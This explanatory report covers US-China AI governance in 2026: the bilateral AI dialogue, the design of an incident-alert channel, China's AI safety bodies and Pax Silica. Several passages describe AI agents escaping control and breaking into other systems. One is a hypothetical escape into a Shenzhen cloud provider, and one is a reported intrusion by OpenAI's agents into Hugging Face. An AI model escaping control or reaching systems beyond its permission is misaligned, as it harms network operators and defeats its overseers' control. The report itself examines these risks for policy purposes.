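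The companies' experience supports her last point, since two competitors found weaknesses separately within months. This evidence is not conclusive, because both have unusually capable unreleased models and others may need longer to catch up. A delay of even a year would be valuable if defenders used it to replace vulnerable systems. But a pause by two American companies would give defenders that time only if no one else was close, which nobody can be sure of.

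The arrangement does not give Goldwasser everything she wants. Anthropic and OpenAI mention consulting only the US government, although banks, hospitals and ministries everywhere use the same internet cryptography. Foreign governments can follow the public advice to change systems, which resembles the first Singapore Consensus's proposal to warn others of a danger without revealing how to exploit it. But those governments cannot judge how urgent the change is, and academic cryptographers outside the small group with access cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat.

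## Government channels between the United States and China, and China's own organisations

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses they had found to the US government, but nobody seems to have had a duty to warn China, where banks and ministries rely on much of the same cryptography. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, but they have not publicly explained how it will work. China is outside the Network of government institutes and has set up its own organisations.

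### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but there was no second round of the Geneva talks.

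Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of a government dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced one. Bessent described a narrow security task, while Guo spoke more broadly of promoting "the development and governance of AI", as The Standard (2026) reported.

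Bessent expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, but he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four months later. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, as part of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

One advantage of attaching AI to the trade talks is that trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention. But finance and commerce ministries know little about testing models, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The American centre that would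 be the obvious choice for this work has had several heads in 2026.

On 24 September, before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump lowered expectations by saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, both governments announced the incident channel and another AI dialogue for November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

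The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but Guo was still saying "AI" on 28 September. Asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, he replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

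### What happened in November

There seems to be no public report that the November round took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article about what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as set for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, treated the leaders' conversation as the round, or missed the date.

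Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the understanding on nuclear weapons reached in Lima. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has only a general appeal by Xi to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentions no military agreement and no session of the AI dialogue.

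Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

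In two months, Trump had moved from no new guardrails to guardrails that had not been defined. That is some progress, but without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell what either government promised. Even in Bessent's version, the word "major" could exclude most cyber operations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel would need

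Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He thinks the two countries only have to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, without having to trust each other first. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the think tank IAPS, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends a light but formal mechanism as a fairly achievable goal.

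Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and they escape and break into a cloud provider in Shenzhen, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The provider's security staff see a large, well-coordinated attack from American addresses. They have no obvious way to tell whether a company has lost control of its agents or the US government has ordered the attack. A message from Washington could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but only if the two governments have settled several things beforehand.

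The two governments first need to define an incident. The escape in Shenzhen is both an AI malfunction and a computer intrusion, and a government could treat it as either. Bessent said in September that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, and gave runaway agents and non-state actors as examples (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). The cryptographic weaknesses would be harder to classify, because they could affect every country even though no model malfunctioned and nobody attacked anyone.

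The two governments also need a threshold for sending an alert. If it is too low, officials will receive so many messages that they stop reading them carefully, and if it is too high, the first message may come after the damage. The American proposal covers incidents that could threaten national security, a standard each government will interpret in its own way. A more workable rule might require an alert within hours whenever a developer has lost control of a system and that system may have reached computers in the other country. Officials can check both conditions without judging how serious the consequences will be.

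Someone also has to answer when the other side calls. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A contact point therefore needs staff on duty at all hours who speak both languages, understand the technology and can wake a decision-maker. It also needs regular use. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case in its title. Monthly test messages would at least show that the line worked.

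In the Shenzhen case, Washington may not know about the escape until the company reports it. Lim and Kok note that the plan leaves out the private sector. Each government would need to require its developers to report quickly, or the channel would carry only what officials happened to find out.

The two governments also need rules on what an alert should disclose. The Chinese provider needs to know when the agents escaped, which systems they may have reached, whether they are still active and how to block them. It does not need the model's parameters or a description of every weakness the agents exploited. Both governments will be tempted to send less than the recipient needs, because an alert reveals what a country's models can do and how well it monitors them. They may also want a promise that the recipient will not use an alert as grounds for sanctions.

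Finally, the recipient has to be able to check the message. A false alert could be a cover for a real attack, or a trick to find out which Chinese systems are vulnerable. The provider could compare the times, network addresses and file fingerprints in the alert with its own logs. A match would show that the sender knew about the intrusion, but not that the intrusion was an accident. To show that, China would need evidence from inside the American company, which it is very unlikely to get. A record of honest alerts about small incidents would help, which is another reason not to set the threshold too high.

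| What the channel needs | What the two governments have settled in public |
|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Nothing precise; American officials speak of serious incidents involving a country's models |
| Threshold for an alert | A possible threat to national security, in the American proposal only |
| Staffed contact point | Nothing |
| Rules on disclosure | Nothing |
| A way to check the message | Nothing |

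EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have settled more in private. On the public evidence, the two governments have agreed to create the channel but do not yet have it working.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

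An incident channel connects governments, but testers and researchers in other countries also need contacts in China. In February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that they presented it as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere.

The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the policy and standards academy CAICT. According to the Chinese account, this structure suits a country whose expertise is spread across many institutions, and the word "development" in the name reflects the official view that safety and progress belong together. A foreign institute can reach several of China's best research groups through this one partner.

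Carnegie researchers who studied the association in 2025 thought its main role was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. It has no known power to demand a model from a developer, but most safety institutes lack that power too. A more important difference from those institutes is that the association seems to have published no tests in its own name. Members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do test models, so a foreign partner that wanted a joint test would probably have to arrange it with a particular laboratory.

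### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi repeated the proposal at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. It is meant to promote collaboration on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In July 2026, China and 28 partners, mainly from the global South, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026).

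Chinese officials present all this as a matter of fairness. The organisation could fill a real gap, because many countries in the global South have no part in the main discussions on AI governance and almost none belong to the Network. A government with few computers and specialists may reasonably prefer an organisation that offers help with development to one that offers guidance on evaluations the government lacks the resources to run.

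Guo says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but sceptics can point out that China has founded a separate organisation that it can influence far more easily. Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to members that adopt technical standards drafted in China. American officials openly pursue the same advantage for their own companies.

The organisation's stated purpose emphasises development more than safety. "Governance rules" and "technical standards" could both cover safety, but the organisation does not seem to have published any safety tests, incident reports or assessments. It is less than six months old, though, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also took a few months to produce its first joint results. A fair test would be whether the organisation helps a member to evaluate a Chinese model independently and lets that member publish a poor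 result.

### How worried are Chinese officials?

Evidence has grown that the officials behind China's organisations take severe AI risks seriously, which would make those organisations matter more for safety. In January 2025 one of the country's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. That November a government white paper on arms control described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In the same period a senior legal scholar argued that the central government should be able to pause AI systems that pose existential risks.

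Chinese government activity on AI safety picked up in the second half of 2026. In July, Xi attended the Shanghai AI conference for the first time. Over the next few months, the AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, and the national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the third version of its AI safety framework, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal use as well as finished products, but the agency has not announced what they will contain.

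The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay creates no duty for any Chinese developer. *Qiushi*'s main readers are party officials, so the essay is less likely than statements made to foreign audiences to be an attempt to gain ground by persuading the leading country to slow down. Its publication there shows officials that the danger is a respectable concern, which may make it easier for regulators to act.

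Specialists who follow China closely are hopeful but guarded. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes on the website of CISS, the university's centre for international security, that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries are converging on the importance of safety. Concordia AI described Chinese experts as "cautiously optimistic" when the dialogue was announced in May, but its own monitoring results have been less encouraging. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. In China, as in the West, practice has so far lagged behind official concern.

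### The case for cooperation and the case for caution

Each government tends to see the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, as the title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) suggests. The argument for cooperating anyway starts with accidents, which can easily cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese models to match the best American ones at hacking soon, so each country is exposed to mistakes in laboratories it cannot inspect.

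Bessent supports both sending alerts and keeping American laboratories in the lead, and the two are compatible. He says that keeping the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A lead helps if it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. But it does not protect against an American accident, and the largest accident so far came from an American company. Chinese network operators would also still need to be told when an intruder is a runaway agent.

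The two governments also share an interest in preventing misuse by third parties, since neither wants criminals or terrorists to have a model that can attack banks or help make a pathogen. But China's strongest developers release open-weight models, and a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors would achieve little if anyone could download one. Concordia AI described the export controls on AI that China introduced in the autumn as "not the end of open weight", which suggests that Chinese policy on this is not about to change.

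Some measures stop short of a ban. When Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. This modest reduction left it far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%, but the decision shows that a leading Chinese developer will accept some loss of ability for safety. The two governments could compare how well such methods work without settling the argument over open weights.

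The most immediate reason for caution is a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to do this, and said they probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless". Reuters later reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Americans who believe that China is copying their models have reason to distrust its promises on AI.

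However, an incident alert would not help a company distil another company's model. Companies do that by sending the model large numbers of questions, which they can do whether or not the governments are talking. The dispute over distillation could still damage the channel indirectly, because American officials are likely to raise it in the same trade consultations that include the AI dialogue.

The concern that sensitive knowledge will leak is more persuasive, and it applies to some parts of the agenda more than others. The incident channel is mainly a protocol, the kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues considered safest. Bessent also wants to exchange methods for testing models before release, which is riskier. The two countries could begin with general methods like those the Network has already published, which China can already read, and each could keep its test questions about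 weapons secret.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and evaluation methods, but only if they are mutual. Concordia AI quotes her as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Her condition rules out having American officials write the tests that Chinese companies take, but the two countries could still agree on tests together, though that would take longer.

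American sceptics may fear that China will prolong the talks to catch up or to get chip restrictions relaxed. According to Asia Times, many Chinese commentators instead suspect Washington, saying that it wanted the talks because it feared losing the race and that it will tighten its controls regardless.

Events have given the American sceptic little support so far. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. The talks evidently did not prevent the new restrictions, although the restrictions soured the atmosphere. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published before they were announced, had supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while limiting exports.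 Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system would do little to reduce competition. This limits the system's value, but it also answers the worry about delay, because a channel that slows nobody down cannot be much use for stalling. The schedule of talks is better evidence for sceptics. If the governments keep announcing rounds that leave no public trace, the dialogue will begin to look like a substitute for action.

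The incident channel therefore seems worth building even for people who distrust the other side, since it takes few resources and reveals little. The case for exchanging tests is less clear and depends on which tests are exchanged.

### What Pax Silica adds

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a group of countries that promise to work with trusted partners to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and India; China is not a member. The group does not test models or assess risks.

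It matters for safety, though safety is not its main purpose, because it gives governments an economic reason to choose a side. All of these members except India also belong to the Network. A member that depends on American chips has something to lose if Washington disapproves of its work with Chinese laboratories, even when that work addresses a risk that everyone shares. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which is also not mainly about safety, gives countries that hope for Chinese technology and training a similar reason to side with China.

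The division is not complete. Restrictions on chips have not shut China out of advanced AI, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers are working around their shortage of computing power. Members of Pax Silica can also work with both sides. Singapore, which belongs to both Pax Silica and the Network, brought American and Chinese developers together for the second Singapore Consensus.
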